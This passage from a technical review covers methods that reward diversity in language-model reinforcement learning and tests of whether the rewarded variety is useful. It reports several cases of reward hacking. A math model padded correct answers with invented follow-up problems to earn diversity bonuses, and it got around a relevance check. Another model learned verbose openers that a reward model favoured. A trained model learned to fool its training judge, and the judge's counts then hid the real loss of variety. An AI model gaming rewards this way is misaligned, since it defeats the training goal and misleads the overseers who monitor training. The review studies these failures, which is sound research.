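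The identity matrix also protected quality. When the researchers reduced its weight from 1 to 0.1 on general instructions, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96%, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### How a model exploited DQO's bonus

At first, Chen and colleagues gave the mathematics model a reward for a correct final answer plus the diversity bonus. The model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly calculated that a girl had 110 coins, then posed and began to solve an unrelated question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The answer checker had already found the 110, so the extra text did not reduce the reward for correctness, and it made the response look different from the others.

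In the simplified model of embeddings used earlier, if irrelevant text lowers the cosine similarity between three responses from 0.888 to 0.665, each response's bonus rises from 0.37 to 0.51. The language model therefore has an incentive to add such text, because it can earn the larger bonus without discovering a new method.

The researchers then multiplied the bonus by the cosine similarity between the response and the question, so that irrelevant text would reduce it. The model got around this check too. After correctly adding up an office worker's lunch and coffee breaks, it made up and solved a second problem about how long the same man walks his dog. The second problem used the same name and style as the question, so the response still counted as relevant.

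Replacing the answer checker with a reward model that scored the whole response solved the problem, because padding then lowered the quality score. Chen and colleagues used this reward model for their reported mathematics results. They regard the need for one as a limitation, because much work on reasoning relies on simple answer checkers.

### DIVER: a capped bonus for right answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, a method that measures an answer's diversity in two ways. The first is 1 minus the answer's average BLEU overlap with the other answers. The second is the share of its equations that appear in no other answer, so an answer with five equations, two of them unique, scores 0.4.

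They built the bonus using potential-based shaping, an older technique that rewards changes in a score instead of the score itself. Each new token earns the diversity of the text after it minus the diversity before it. If diversity goes from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.2 and finally to 0.5, the steps earn +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. These add up to 0.5, the diversity of the finished answer, so the software never has to measure unfinished ones. (The full formula also includes a discount for later steps.)

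Hu and colleagues state that this bonus cannot change which policies are best. The usual proof requires the score to end at the same value whatever the agent does, so that the bonus cancels out of every comparison. In DIVER it ends at each answer's own diversity. Two right answers with diversities of 0.2 and 0.5 are equally good when only correctness counts, but the second earns more with the bonus. The guarantee therefore does not protect the original goal, and DIVER depends on its other safeguards:

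reward = r + λ × (diversity, up to a cap), with the bonus only for right answers

The researchers also reduce λ during training, as Jiang and Lu did for their teams.

In their own comparison, when the bonus also went to wrong answers, responses became extremely long and test scores fell sharply. A length penalty kept responses shorter, but accuracy stayed poor. Neither problem appeared when only right answers received the bonus.

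DIVER's best version averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests with a Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO that allows larger increases for unlikely words. On three tests outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. Its pass@32 on the 2025 AIME was 50.0%, which was 6.7 points above another exploration method, a difference of only two problems out of 30. Every reinforcement-learning method in these tests did better than the original model with up to 1,024 samples per problem, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce pass@k at large k.

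### SetPO: credit without a correctness test

SetPO comes from a different team than Darling. Li and colleagues add each answer's leave-one-out contribution to the group's diversity, sᵢ, after GRPO has computed the advantage from correctness:

total advantage = Aᵢ + λsᵢ

The bonus does not depend on whether the answer is right. In the earlier example of two identical answers and an unrelated third, the third contributed about +0.42. If it is the only right answer, both the correctness term and the bonus raise its advantage. If it is the only wrong answer, its correctness advantage is −1.41, so its total advantage is negative if λ is below about 3.3.

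In a group where every answer is wrong, however, the correctness advantages are all zero and diversity alone determines the update. Training then reinforces the most unusual mistake, which could help the model find a method that works or could only make its mistakes more unusual. When every answer is right, the diversity reward is useful because the model can still learn to use its rarer methods, whereas with ordinary GRPO it would learn nothing from such a group.

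Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with six answers per question. Adding SetPO to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 across six mathematics tests from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO that skips groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, raised the average from 51.7% to 53.8%. Some of the improvement over GRPO may therefore be improvement that a better training method would provide anyway.

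Another test used the Countdown game to measure variety without embeddings. Players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and a program can check the result. With SetPO and seven answers per question in training, a model found at least two different correct solutions to 415 problems, up from 351. The average number of different solutions on those problems rose from 2.3 to 3.5. This is good evidence that the variety included correct solutions, not only different wording.

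### Uniqueness-Aware RL: sharing credit among similar solutions

Embeddings and word counts can mistake a change in presentation for a new method. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, illustrate this with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions that use the quadratic formula, one with more intermediate steps, may look different, but factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different strategy. Their method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, has a larger language model from the same family sort all the answers to a problem by strategy. If f answers share a strategy, each one's advantage becomes

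(GRPO advantage) × 1/f^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose four of eight answers are right, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Three of the right answers share a strategy and the fourth uses its own. With α = 1, the fourth answer has a weight of 1 and the other three have a weight of 1/3 each. The three answers that share a strategy then receive a total advantage of +1, the same as the fourth answer. With ordinary GRPO, the totals would be +3 and +1. Unlike Darling, this method never gives a right answer a negative advantage.

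The judge also groups wrong answers by strategy, which has two less obvious effects. First, an unusual attempt that fails is penalized more than a common one. If four wrong answers share a strategy, each receives only −1/4, while a wrong answer with its own strategy receives the full −1. Second, a difficult method that works only occasionally gets little credit when it succeeds, because the weight of the only right answer falls from 1 to 1/4 if three failed attempts used the same strategy.

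The researchers averaged pass@k over all values of k up to a limit. On the AIME, with k up to 256, the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 0.302, compared with 0.273 after ordinary GRPO and 0.335 after Uniqueness-Aware RL. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Uniqueness-Aware RL only matched the original model's 0.291, while GRPO scored 0.273. With the newer Qwen3 model and k up to 128, Uniqueness-Aware RL scored 0.264 on those questions, just above the 0.261 of a method that protects rare but influential words. Uniqueness-Aware RL clearly reduced the loss caused by GRPO, but its advantage over other methods for doing so was small.

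### Forty Shades of Blue: one model in several roles

Making one model's samples more diverse does not coordinate them. If a model chooses at random among four equally likely strategies, four copies of it will use only 2.7 different strategies on average. Four agents that had each learned a different strategy would use all four. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) moves toward this with a method called MoDA, which trains one model under six system prompts, such as "You are role 3", that differ only in the number. These roles count as six agents, but they do not read one another's answers.

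Each role writes one answer to the same request. An answer's diversity is

dᵢ = smallest value of (1 − cosine similarity)/2 between it and any other role's answer

Two identical answers therefore both score 0, however far they are from the rest. The number in the prompt doesn't raise the score by itself, whereas in Jiang and Lu's method, agents that behaved identically could get the full bonus if their numbers were visible. An answer could still look different by mentioning its role's number, so MoDA penalizes that, along with excessive length and switching languages.

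The bonus also depends on quality. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each request, and a reward model scores them. The threshold for the bonus is

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. Only answers that score at least 3.5 earn the diversity bonus. Every answer receives a separate reward or penalty for quality.

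The title comes from a test in which the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times. MoDA named 40 different shades, and the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model named 18. On other open-ended requests, the average embedding distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and the Vendi Score from 1.8 to 4.4. The best competing method reached 0.27 and 2.9. Numbered roles without training produced much less variety. The training reward was itself based on embedding distance, though, and a separate classifier that judged whether two answers differed showed a smaller rise, from 0.40 to 0.47.

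Without role numbers, the model's average score on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% before training to 73.2% after. Nearly all of that gain came from three multiple-choice tests. When the researchers allowed the model to reason before answering, the average rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%.

Rewarding diversity did not help on every task. On the task of proposing a scientific paper from earlier work, distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.18, and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. With reasoning allowed, distance on another set of open-ended requests rose from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On the requests with the largest increase, where distance reached 0.91, the reported quality score came from the seven general tests, not from the varied answers. A distance that large means that the answers had almost nothing in common as measured by the encoder. Some short answers could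 plausibly differ that much, but it is also possible that some answers did not address the request.

### Comparing the safeguards

Each of these methods tries to prevent a model from earning more reward for diversity than for quality, but the safeguards address different problems. Suppose one right answer is plain and has a diversity of 0.2, another is padded with irrelevant text and has a diversity of 0.6, and a wrong answer is so odd that its diversity is 0.9. The table compares their rewards under several rules, using invented numbers and a weight of 2 wherever a rule adds diversity. In the last row, a scorer that reads the whole response gives the padded answer a quality of 0.3 instead of 1.

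| Rule | Plain right answer | Padded right answer | Odd wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add diversity | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Add diversity, capped at 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Add diversity for right answers only | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Multiply quality by diversity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Multiply, and score the whole response | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |

Adding a diversity bonus to the correctness reward fails here because an unusual wrong answer earns more than an ordinary right one. Multiplying the two, or giving the bonus only to right answers, fixes that. Neither prevents padding, because a padded answer is still right. Multiplying even increases the relative gain from padding, which triples the reward. A cap limits that gain but does not remove the incentive to pad.

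Scoring the whole response addresses padding directly, as it did for DQO, but works only if the diversity bonus is small enough. If the bonus is added with a weight of 2, the padded answer still earns 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, more than the plain answer's 1.4. With a weight of 1, the padded answer earns 0.9 and the plain answer 1.2.

The experiments on multiplying and adding the two rewards seem to disagree. Li and colleagues found only a small difference for Darling, with 5.49 distinct answers when they multiplied and 5.23 when they added. *Forty Shades of Blue* found that the results of adding depended heavily on the weight. A weight of 1 produced little variety, while weights of 10 and 100 produced more but lowered accuracy when the model answered in its roles. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues first put both rewards on the same scale, which makes the weight much easier to choose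 and leaves multiplication as mainly a convenience.

A reward model that scores whole responses can also have weaknesses. The one in *Forty Shades of Blue* gave higher scores to long answers, and the model GLM-4-9B learned to begin with unnecessary phrases such as "As a model". The quality score for its responses to open-ended requests fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting these openings raised the score to 3.3, so they accounted for less than half of the drop.

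None of these safeguards measures whether a difference is useful. A correct, well-written answer that only rearranges its equations passes the correctness test and scores well with the reward model, but DIVER's equation score can still count it as new. Darling's classifier and the judge in Uniqueness-Aware RL are meant to ignore such changes, so those methods depend on how reliably another model identifies a different strategy. Later tests of DQO, DIVER and judge-based rewards examined whether the rewarded variety was useful.

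## 2025 to 2026: training several language models together

Between January 2025 and November 2026, several research groups trained whole teams of models rather than training one model to vary its answers. What one agent wrote affected how the others learned. One method, CORE, rewards a model for differing from its partner. The others rely on separate training data, different model families or a division of labor, so they show how much variety a team can have without a diversity reward.

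### Separate training data for each copy

In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) started with identical copies of one model. Three copies answered each of 500 questions, and three others, the critics, read summaries of those answers and gave revised answers. The researchers used the majority vote on the revised answers in place of an answer key. Each answering copy trained only on its own answers that matched the vote. Each critic trained on its own exchanges that ended in the majority answer, including some that had begun with a different answer.

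This training doesn't reward difference, but Subramaniam and colleagues use a simple model to explain how copies could still specialize. In the model, each copy has a skill level in each of three topics. Each round of training multiplies every skill by 1 plus that skill, then rescales the three to add up to 1. Skills of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 become about 0.418, 0.291 and 0.291, so a small lead in one topic keeps growing. But nothing steers the copies toward different topics. If three copies each drift toward a topic at random, they cover all three topics only 22% of the time.

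The benefit appeared over several rounds. On the easier levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, a team based on the model Phi-3 scored 58.8% after one round and 66.0% after five. When all the agents used one shared retrained model, accuracy peaked after the first round and then fell, and their answers became much more alike. The embedding distance between the separately trained copies' answers stayed about the same throughout.

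After a single round, the case for separate copies is weaker. For all four base models that Subramaniam and colleagues used, separate answering copies without trained critics did no better on MATH than one shared model. With Phi-3, for example, the separate copies scored 56.6% and the shared model scored 56.8%. Adding trained critics raised the separate copies' score to 58.8%, a gain of about one standard error.

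### CORE: a hint from the model that succeeded

In CORE, Mishra and colleagues train two different models together on problems with known answers. In the first, "cold" round, each model writes two solutions to a problem without seeing the other's. If any solution is right, the software picks the best one, deletes its final answer and shortens it to at most 1,536 tokens. In the second round, each model writes one more solution, usually with this text as a hint. A model that failed in the cold round and succeeds with the hint earns a rescue bonus.

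Each solution's reward is a weighted sum of

correctness + exploration + rescue bonus + difficulty bonus + difference from the partner

Correctness is worth 1 for a right answer, plus up to 0.3 for partial overlap with it. The difficulty bonus pays more for a right answer when few of the solutions to that problem are right. Exploration and difference from the partner are the two diversity rewards, and both use the same distance between solutions:

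d = 0.6 × (1 − cosine similarity) + 0.4 × (1 − overlap in operations)

The software searches each solution for signs of operations such as addition, substitution or case analysis. The overlap between two solutions is the number of operations found in both divided by the number found in either. If two solutions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and use the same two operations, their distance is 0.06. If one of them also contains a needless simplification, the overlap falls to 2/3 and the distance rises to 0.19, so a cosmetic step can triple the measured difference. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their distance can also rate two solutions as diverse when both rest on the same false assumption.

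For the exploration reward, the software builds a set of varied solutions, adding a solution only if it is at least 0.15 away from every solution already in the set. Only solutions outside the set can earn the reward, which is the distance to the nearest member minus 0.15, or zero if the result is negative. Read literally, this rule seems never to give a reward, because any solution far enough away to earn one would have joined the set, which has room for ten solutions when there are only six. The program the researchers ran may differ from the published formula.

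The reward for differing from the partner has a weight of about 0.1. If at least one of the partner's solutions passes a quality threshold, a solution earns its distance from the partner's most similar solution, minus a margin. This condition is meant to prevent rewards for arbitrary differences, but it checks the partner's solutions, not the one being rewarded. A wrong solution can therefore earn the reward when the partner is right. If all the partner's solutions are poor, a right solution earns nothing for differing from them, even though that is when the difference helps the team most.

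### What a pair gains over its better member

Suppose the weaker model solves a problem with probability p₁, the stronger with probability p₂, and both do with probability p₁₂. The chance that at least one succeeds is

p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂

because adding p₁ and p₂ counts the problems that both solve twice. Subtracting p₂ gives the team's gain over its better member:

gain = p₁ − p₁₂ = chance that the weaker model is right and the stronger is wrong

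If the stronger model solves 70 of 100 problems, the weaker solves 60, and they have 50 in common, the team solves 80. The gain of 10 comes from the problems that only the weaker model solves. This identity is exact, like the ambiguity decomposition for averages, but it does not count disagreements between two wrong answers. The gain cannot exceed the weaker model's accuracy or the stronger model's error rate.

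A larger gain does not always mean a better team. If the stronger model can no longer solve 10 of the 50 shared problems, each model solves 60 and the gain doubles to 20, but the team still solves 80.

Mishra and colleagues tested two pairs on GSM8K, MATH, AIME problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A pair of Qwen models scored 99.54% on GSM8K, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning with Ministral-3-3B scored 92.08% on MATH, though the abstract attributes both scores to the same pair. For the results in the table, each model wrote two solutions, and the team succeeded if any of the four was right. The last column gives the gain for the same models trained separately with SD-E², an earlier method that rewards a single model for exploring varied solutions.

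| Pair | Test | Better member (%) | Team (%) | Gain (points) | Gain after separate training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 93.33 | 99.54 | 6.21 | 2.15 |
| Qwen | MATH | 72.52 | 80.80 | 8.28 | 2.70 |
| Qwen | AIME | 17.04 | 20.45 | 3.41 | 3.00 |
| Qwen | GPQA | 13.05 | 17.80 | 4.75 | 1.85 |
| Phi and Ministral | GSM8K | 91.10 | 96.72 | 5.62 | 1.15 |
| Phi and Ministral | MATH | 90.01 | 92.08 | 2.07 | 3.88 |
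| Phi and Ministral | AIME | 76.64 | 79.65 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Phi and Ministral | GPQA | 75.26 | 77.34 | 2.08 | 5.03 |

The Qwen models complemented each other better after CORE on every test. On GSM8K, both models failed on the same 0.46% of problems, almost exactly the 0.47% expected if their errors were independent. For Phi and Ministral, the gain on MATH and GPQA was smaller than after separate training. Their team score on MATH still rose from 77.70% to 92.08%, because each model became much more accurate.

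The team also gets four attempts while its better member gets two, so a fairer comparison gives each two. One solution each from Phi and Ministral included a right answer on 88.42% of MATH problems, compared with 90.01% for two solutions from Phi alone. Phi alone was also ahead on AIME (76.64% against 71.42%) and GPQA (75.26% against 70.18%). On these tests, adding a second solution from Phi helped more than adding one from Ministral. The comparison is not exact, because the single solutions may have been sampled with less randomness. For the Qwen pair, one solution from each model did better than two from either on all four tests.

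All of these are oracle scores, which assume that the right answer is always chosen if any model gives it. Two models cannot settle a disagreement by voting, so Mishra and colleagues added a larger Ministral model and tested voting on AIME problems. The best single model scored 78.45%, a majority vote 81.20% and the oracle 82.60%. The vote achieved about two thirds of the possible gain, although 2.75 points is only about five of the 193 problems. Another rule, which took the unanimous answer if there was one and the majority answer otherwise, scored 80.40%. By that description, both rules should choose the same answer, so the difference probably reflects chance or how ties were handled.

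### How much of CORE's gain comes from its diversity rewards

Mishra and colleagues removed parts of CORE one at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the Phi and Ministral team's oracle score fell after each removal.

| Part removed | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round, with its hints | 3.18 | 4.85 | 5.14 |
| Reward for differing from the partner | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.74 |
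| Exploration reward | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.44 |

No experiment removed both diversity rewards at once. If their effects add up, they account for 3.7 to 4.2 points on these tests. CORE beat the separately trained pair by 14.4 points on MATH, 19.5 on AIME and 22.1 on GPQA, so the diversity rewards would account for about a quarter of the improvement on MATH and a fifth on AIME and GPQA. For the Qwen pair on GSM8K, they would account for 0.8 of the 12.3 points.

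The hints explain roughly another quarter of the improvement on the harder tests. More than half therefore has some other cause, most likely the ordinary reward for correct answers, but Mishra and colleagues did not train a pair with that reward alone. They also found that several answers marked wrong were only badly formatted, so part of the improvement may come from learning to format answers correctly.

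The evidence that rewarding a model for differing from its partner helps is strongest on MATH, where the gain of 2.18 points is about 55 of 2,500 problems. On GPQA, with 90 questions, the gain of 2.74 points is fewer than three questions. The published results do not show how accurate each model was without the reward, so the reward may have made the models' mistakes more complementary, or it may have improved each model by making it explore more.

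### Co-RL: rewarding agreement with another model

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement rather than diversity and needs no answer key. Two models with separate parameters each write 12 answers to a question, and neither reads the other's solutions. Each model's most common answer becomes the target for the other. An answer that matches the target gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0. GRPO then updates each model using these rewards.

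Suppose model A attempts the treasure-chest problem twelve times, answering 560 seven times and 595, the right answer, five times, while model B most often answers 595. Training model A on model B's most common answer gives model A's five right answers an advantage of about +1.18 and its seven wrong ones about −0.85. If model A had trained on its own most common answer, it would have learned to answer 560 more often. But if model B had favored 560, training on its answer would have strengthened model A's mistake.

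The partner is useful only if it makes different mistakes, so Yang and colleagues paired Qwen models with Llama models, which have different designs and training data. In a version called Co-RL+, one model also sees reworded questions. One rewording turns a plain question about the vertical asymptotes of a graph into a question about the temperature of a chemical reaction.

Co-RL+ raised the average score on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Across the four models, the average was 44.0% before training, 47.9% when each model trained alone on its own majority answers, and 49.8% with Co-RL+, so the partner and the added variety contributed about a third of the total gain. Training with the true answers gave an average of 48.9%, slightly lower than Co-RL+.

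Pairs of models from the same family became alike faster. At the end of training, their majority answers agreed on 79.8% of questions, compared with 68.4% for mixed families and 60.4% for Co-RL+. Across twelve runs, those with less agreement tended to improve more over self-training (a correlation of 0.88 after adjusting for differences between models). This does not prove that disagreement caused the improvement, because the changes that reduced agreement could also help in other ways, as when rewording the questions gives a model more varied training material.

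Measurements before training suggest that mixing model families helps because it makes shared mistakes rarer, and shared mistakes are the ones that an agreement reward reinforces. On 500 MATH problems, two answers from Qwen2.5-7B were both wrong and identical 5.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for one answer from that model and one from Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed pair was less likely to include a right answer (71.4% against 74.6%) because the Llama model was weaker.

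Models that help each other in training do not necessarily do better by voting together. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over four answers from each model in a pair, then compared this with eight answers from one model. On three mathematics tests, the smaller pair averaged 66.9%, while its better member averaged 65.9% alone. The larger pair averaged 72.3%, below the 73.0% its Qwen model averaged alone.

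### How agreement rewards lock in an answer

A model trained to agree with itself tends to settle on the answer it already gives most often. Suppose it gives one answer 40% of the time and two others 30% each, and each answer's reward is the chance that another sample matches it. The leading answer's reward is 0.4, the others' is 0.3, and the average is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. Training reinforces the leading answer, right or wrong, because its reward is above average. That makes the answer more common, which raises its reward further.

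*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) proved a version of this for a simplified model of training. If the pull toward other answers is too weak, training from almost every starting point leads to the answer that was initially most common.

The clearest argument for variety in Co-RL is Yang and colleagues' analysis of two models that choose between a right answer and a single wrong one. The models start with chances p and q of being right. A model that trains on its own majority answer ends up always right if its chance starts above 1/2 and always wrong if it starts below. Under Co-RL, both models end up right if p + q is above 1 and wrong if it is below. A model that is right 90% of the time can therefore correct one that is right 20% of the time. If the two models are identical, p equals q, so each must again start above 1/2 and the partner adds nothing.

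The partner can also do harm. If the models start at 0.6 and 0.3, self-training leaves one of them right, while Co-RL makes both wrong. If every combination of p and q is equally likely, self-training leaves both models right a quarter of the time and exactly one right half the time, while Co-RL leaves both right half the time and both wrong the other half. Average accuracy is the same, but a team with a reliable checker would succeed 75% of the time after self-training and 50% after Co-RL. Co-RL has an advantage only if the model that is right tends to be more confident than the model that is wrong. The theory also predicts that the two models eventually agree on everything, which removes the differences that made the partner useful.

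A diversity reward can slow this process. Hwang and Hwang tested one on a single model trained on its own majority answers. They added c × log(G/N) to each answer's reward, where G is the number of answers in the group, N is how many times that answer appears, and c is a weight. If seven of eight answers agree, the common answer gets 1 + c log(8/7) and the rare one gets c log 8. The rare answer gets more when c log 7 is above 1, or c is above about 0.514.

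This threshold depends on where the bonus is added, so a weight that works in one implementation can fail in another. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.33 for this group without the bonus. If the bonus is added after that division, the common answer's lead has already grown from 1 to about 3, and c must exceed about 1.55. For a model whose answers are still varied, the threshold is about 1.38.

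In their experiment, a small Qwen model trained on 128 MATH problems, chosen so that its majority answer before training was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of eligible problems. With c = 0.6 and the bonus added before the division, it did so on at most 1.9%. With the same c and the bonus added after the division, it did so on 62% to 77%.

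The bonus raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%, close to the untrained model's 35.4%. When another model chose among 32 answers, accuracy was 52.6% without the bonus and 56.9% with it. The untrained model scored 60.3%, so the bonus recovered only part of the accuracy lost in training. Hwang and Hwang also showed that, in the simplified model, a bonus that treats all answers alike cannot change how they rank by frequency. It can keep a right answer from disappearing but cannot help it overtake a more common wrong one. Overtaking it requires outside information, such as an answer key, a checker or a partner that makes different mistakes.

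### Avalon-M1: a shared reward and no diversity term

Agents can also take on different roles when they are rewarded only for the team's result. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organization. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others by writing a role description for each. All of them use the same parameters, so they differ only in their instructions and what they have read. They share files and post on a message board.

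The software adds up the team's reward for the task and gives every agent's tokens the same advantage, without estimating who contributed what. A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. There is no reward for differing from one another, but there is a penalty for hiring fewer agents than the budget allows, so team size is not evidence that hiring was useful.

The roles still changed during training. In software-building tasks, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Verification roles rose by 13.5 percentage points, and building roles fell by 25.8 points. The share of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. These tasks have separable parts, such as writing code and testing it, so the task reward itself can favor a division of labor, as in the theory of Amir and colleagues.

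Zarov and colleagues compared teams of up to eight hires with eight copies of a model that worked alone, with the same model then picking one of the copies' answers. The teams scored less than a point higher on average across 14 tests. They did much better on JobBench, a test of professional work (37.0% against 25.2%), where agents can divide a task and combine the parts. The independent copies did better at searching for information on BrowseComp-Internal (35.8% against 28.0%), where one successful attempt is enough if the model picks it. On average, random differences between identical copies therefore helped about as much as learned roles, although the independent copies took about 1.8 times as long.

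The organization also beat a single agent partly because it wrote more text. On the 11 tests where the organization did better, a single agent made to write as many tokens as the whole organization achieved about four fifths of the gain. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with a diversity reward, so it is unknown whether that reward would have improved the division of labor or only made the job titles more varied.

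## 2026: tests of whether rewarded variety is useful

The designers of diversity rewards often measured variety with the score they had rewarded, or a similar one. In 2026, three groups ran other checks. Lee and colleagues counted the approaches in solutions by models trained with DQO and DIVER. Kong and colleagues read the conversations of agents trained to say something different. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues) tested whether an agent trained to vary its route could still finish a task when one route was closed.

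### Do people agree on what a different approach is?

Lee and colleagues needed a standard that did not depend on wording. They took 20 competition problems and, for each, four pairs of correct solutions written by language models. Seventeen people with degrees in engineering-related fields judged whether the solutions in a pair used the same approach, with two people judging each pair. The two agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%). The researchers had chosen equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs, so guessing would have produced agreement on about half. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, where what counts as an approach is evidently less clear.

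The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves and then compared all 80 labels with the verdicts of their GPT-5.2 judge. The judge matched 85% of the labels, including 62 of the 64 on which both people had agreed, which implies that it matched only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. The judge is therefore reliable when people find the distinction clear, but unreliable on borderline pairs.

### Rewording can score higher than a new method

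Lee and colleagues next tested whether ordinary diversity scores can distinguish a new approach from a new presentation. They reworded each solution without changing its approach. Light rewrites changed only words or notation, while heavier ones also changed the layout, for example from a compact list of equations to a full explanation. They measured distance by shared two-word sequences and by embeddings. On both measures, two solutions with the same approach were further apart after a light rewrite than two original solutions with different approaches. Heavier rewrites added little further distance.

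This is a lopsided test of measurement because the researchers left the different-approach solutions in their original wording, and rewording would have made those score as more different too. But it resembles training, where rewording raises the score more easily than finding a new approach does.

They also tested whether the scores could rank whole sets of solutions. Each comparison used two sets of four correct solutions, with one set containing one more approach than the other. Besides the two measures above, they tried Self-BLEU, the share of unique equations, and a method that splits each solution into steps before comparing embeddings. The scores worked well for distinguishing one approach from two, but much worse for distinguishing two from three or three from four. The pattern was the same on olympiad problems and with other encoders.

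Part of that drop follows from arithmetic. Four solutions that share one approach form six same-approach pairs. Dividing them evenly between two approaches leaves two such pairs, and adding a third and then a fourth approach removes only one more pair each time. A score that averages over pairs therefore has to detect a change only a quarter as large when a third or fourth approach is added. A reward has to detect that smaller change to encourage a third approach.

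### What DQO and DIVER made more varied

Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with ordinary GRPO, with DQO, and with two versions of DIVER, one that rewards unusual wording and one that rewards unusual equations. They used the judge to estimate how many approaches would appear among 16 correct solutions. The estimates come from 150 problems that have several workable approaches and that every version of the smaller model could solve reasonably often.

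| Training | 3 billion parameters, one run | 3 billion parameters, three runs (mean ± standard deviation) | 7 billion parameters, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | – | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.573 |

Every trained model used fewer approaches than the model it started from. In the single run of the smaller model, DQO and the equation version of DIVER kept slightly more approaches than GRPO. Over three runs, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. When Claude Sonnet 5 rather than GPT-5.2 judged the single run, both methods kept fewer approaches than GRPO (1.766 and 1.712, against 1.791). With the larger model, GRPO kept the most approaches. When the researchers doubled the length of training, DQO kept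 more approaches than GRPO (1.587 against 1.450), but its accuracy was lower (25.9% against 31.4%).

DIVER's own scores held up during this training, and between steps 25 and 100 they rose. To find out where the rise came from, the researchers divided the average difference in wording into two parts:

average difference = s × (average within an approach) + (1 − s) × (average between approaches)

where s is the share of pairs that use the same approach. Suppose s is 60%, and the averages are 0.4 within an approach and 0.6 between approaches. The overall average is 0.48. If rewording raises the average within an approach to 0.5, the overall average becomes 0.54, although the model uses the same approaches as before.

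In the actual training run, 80.6% of the gain came from greater differences between solutions with the same approach, so most of the gain required no new approach. This does not prove that the reward acted mainly on same-approach pairs. If all the distances had grown equally, those pairs would have contributed a share of the gain equal to s, which was probably high because the model used so few approaches.

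The evidence on equations is clearer. The proportion of unique equations rose sharply among solutions that used the same approach, but stayed about the same in sets that mixed two approaches.

### Paying a model for a judge's verdict

If scores based on wording are the problem, one remedy is to base the reward on a judge that ignores wording. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smaller model. GPT-5.2 would have been expensive to use throughout training, so they gave the same instructions to an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. This judge sorted the correct answers in each group of eight by approach. Each correct answer earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n was the number of correct answers in the group that used its approach. Other versions used 1/n or a smoothed form of 1/√n.

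The square root favors an even spread. Eight correct answers split 4 and 4 between two approaches earn a total of 4.0, compared with 3.65 if they are split 7 and 1, and 2.83 if all eight use one approach. With 1/n, the 4 and 4 split and the 7 and 1 split both earn 2.

After training, the researchers counted approaches with the judge that had set the reward and with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in training.

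| Training | Approaches by the training judge | Approaches by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Smoothed bonus | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.708 | 1.492 |

With the 1/√n bonus, the number of approaches fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than the training judge before training and after ordinary GRPO, but fewer after training with any version of the judge's reward. This reversal appeared within the first few steps of training. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge would count as different.

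The model did not exploit the judge very successfully. Even by the training judge's count of approaches, one version of the bonus ended below GRPO, one level with it and one slightly above. The judge's errors mostly hid a loss of approaches rather than creating an apparent gain. This is still a serious problem for anyone who monitors training with the same judge that sets the reward, because the counts would look almost normal.

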